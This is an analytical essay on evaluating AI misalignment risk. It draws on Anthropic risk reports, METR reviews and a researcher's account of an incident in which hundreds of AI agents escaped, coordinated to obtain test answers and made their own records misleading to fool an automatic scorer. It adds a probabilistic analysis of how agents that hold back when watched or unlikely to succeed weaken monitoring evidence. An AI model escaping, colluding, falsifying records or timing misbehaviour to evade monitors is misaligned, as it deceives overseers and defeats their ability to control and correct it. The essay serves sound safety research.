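In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still claimed that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The first limitation it listed was that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believed. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because it was more concerned that models could make their actions harder for monitors to see.

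Outside checks on this reasoning have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, but relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, though it made no redactions. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

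### A change of mind after July 2026

Ajeya Cotra helped lead METR's assessment of the four companies and later investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she listed five things she had been wrong about. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately and were seeking the answers to the test, but hundreds had worked as a group.

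Cotra's last surprise bears most directly on whether people can count on visible mistakes. She had not previously seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour, but in about 7% of these transcripts, an agent had made parts of its own record misleading. These seemed to be small trials and were fairly obvious, though she couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but human reviewers might have relied on the same records.

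Cotra concluded that the incident was far more serious than any other publicly documented case of misalignment. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and she wasn't sure there would be another warning. Her judgment is an impression of how serious the agents' motives and achievements were, and it doesn't measure their reliability. The agents still made many visible mistakes, and Hugging Face detected them. But METR's finding that no agent in its register had tampered effectively with its logs is now less reassuring, because agents have since worked hard to do so.

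In its May assessment, METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second assessment of this kind yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive confidential information from Anthropic, but it concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research and doesn't settle whether agents have become better at staying hidden. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, although it thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold.

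### What good behaviour shows

The absence of serious incidents also reassures assessors. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The value of a clean record depends partly on how often people would catch an attempt at misuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent would attempt serious misuse given an opportunity. Out of a thousand such agents, 200 would try. If people catch 90% of attempts, they catch 180 agents and miss 20, which is about 2% of the 820 agents that appear well behaved. If people catch only 20% of attempts, they miss 160 agents, which is about 17% of the 960 that appear well behaved.

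An agent that expects to fail may not attempt misuse. Suppose 180 of the 200 agents willing to misuse their access hold back for this reason. Only 20 make an attempt, and monitoring that detects 90% of attempts catches 18 of them. Of the 982 agents that appear well behaved, 182, or about 19%, would still misuse their access if they expected to succeed. Even with such effective monitoring, an agent's apparent good behaviour barely lowers the estimated chance that it would misuse its access from the original 20%.

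| How often a willing agent makes an attempt | Chance it is willing, if people catch 90% of attempts and see none | Chance it is willing, if people catch 20% of attempts and see none |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2% | 17% |
| One time in ten | 19% | 20% |

In general, if *h* is the initial chance that an agent is willing, *a* the chance that a willing agent makes an attempt, and *d* the chance that people catch it, then

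P(willing, given that nobody sees an attempt) = h(1 − ad) / (1 − h × a × d).

A longer record without visible misuse is more reassuring if an agent willing to misuse its access decides afresh at each opportunity. Suppose such an agent has a one in ten chance of making an attempt each time, and 90% of attempts are detected. Fifty opportunities without a detected attempt would then lower the chance that the agent is willing from 20% to about 0.2%. But if a willing agent always waits until it expects to succeed, and so far it has never expected to, the chance remains 20% even after fifty clean opportunities.

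There is some evidence that today's agents would not wait so carefully. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their chances of success, and the models in Rein's test could hardly tell good plans from bad ones. If an agent with such poor judgement were willing to misuse its access, it would probably make some hopeless attempts, so its good behaviour is stronger evidence that it is unwilling than the same behaviour from an agent with better judgement. If developers improve agents' judgement, a clean record will become weaker evidence even if the agents get no better at hiding.

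An agent could also hold back whenever it suspects that someone is watching, even if it doesn't judge its chances accurately. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned models may recognise tests more consistently, and better understand how people monitor them, than researchers believe. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but acknowledges that its methods for measuring whether a model has recognised a test are imperfect.
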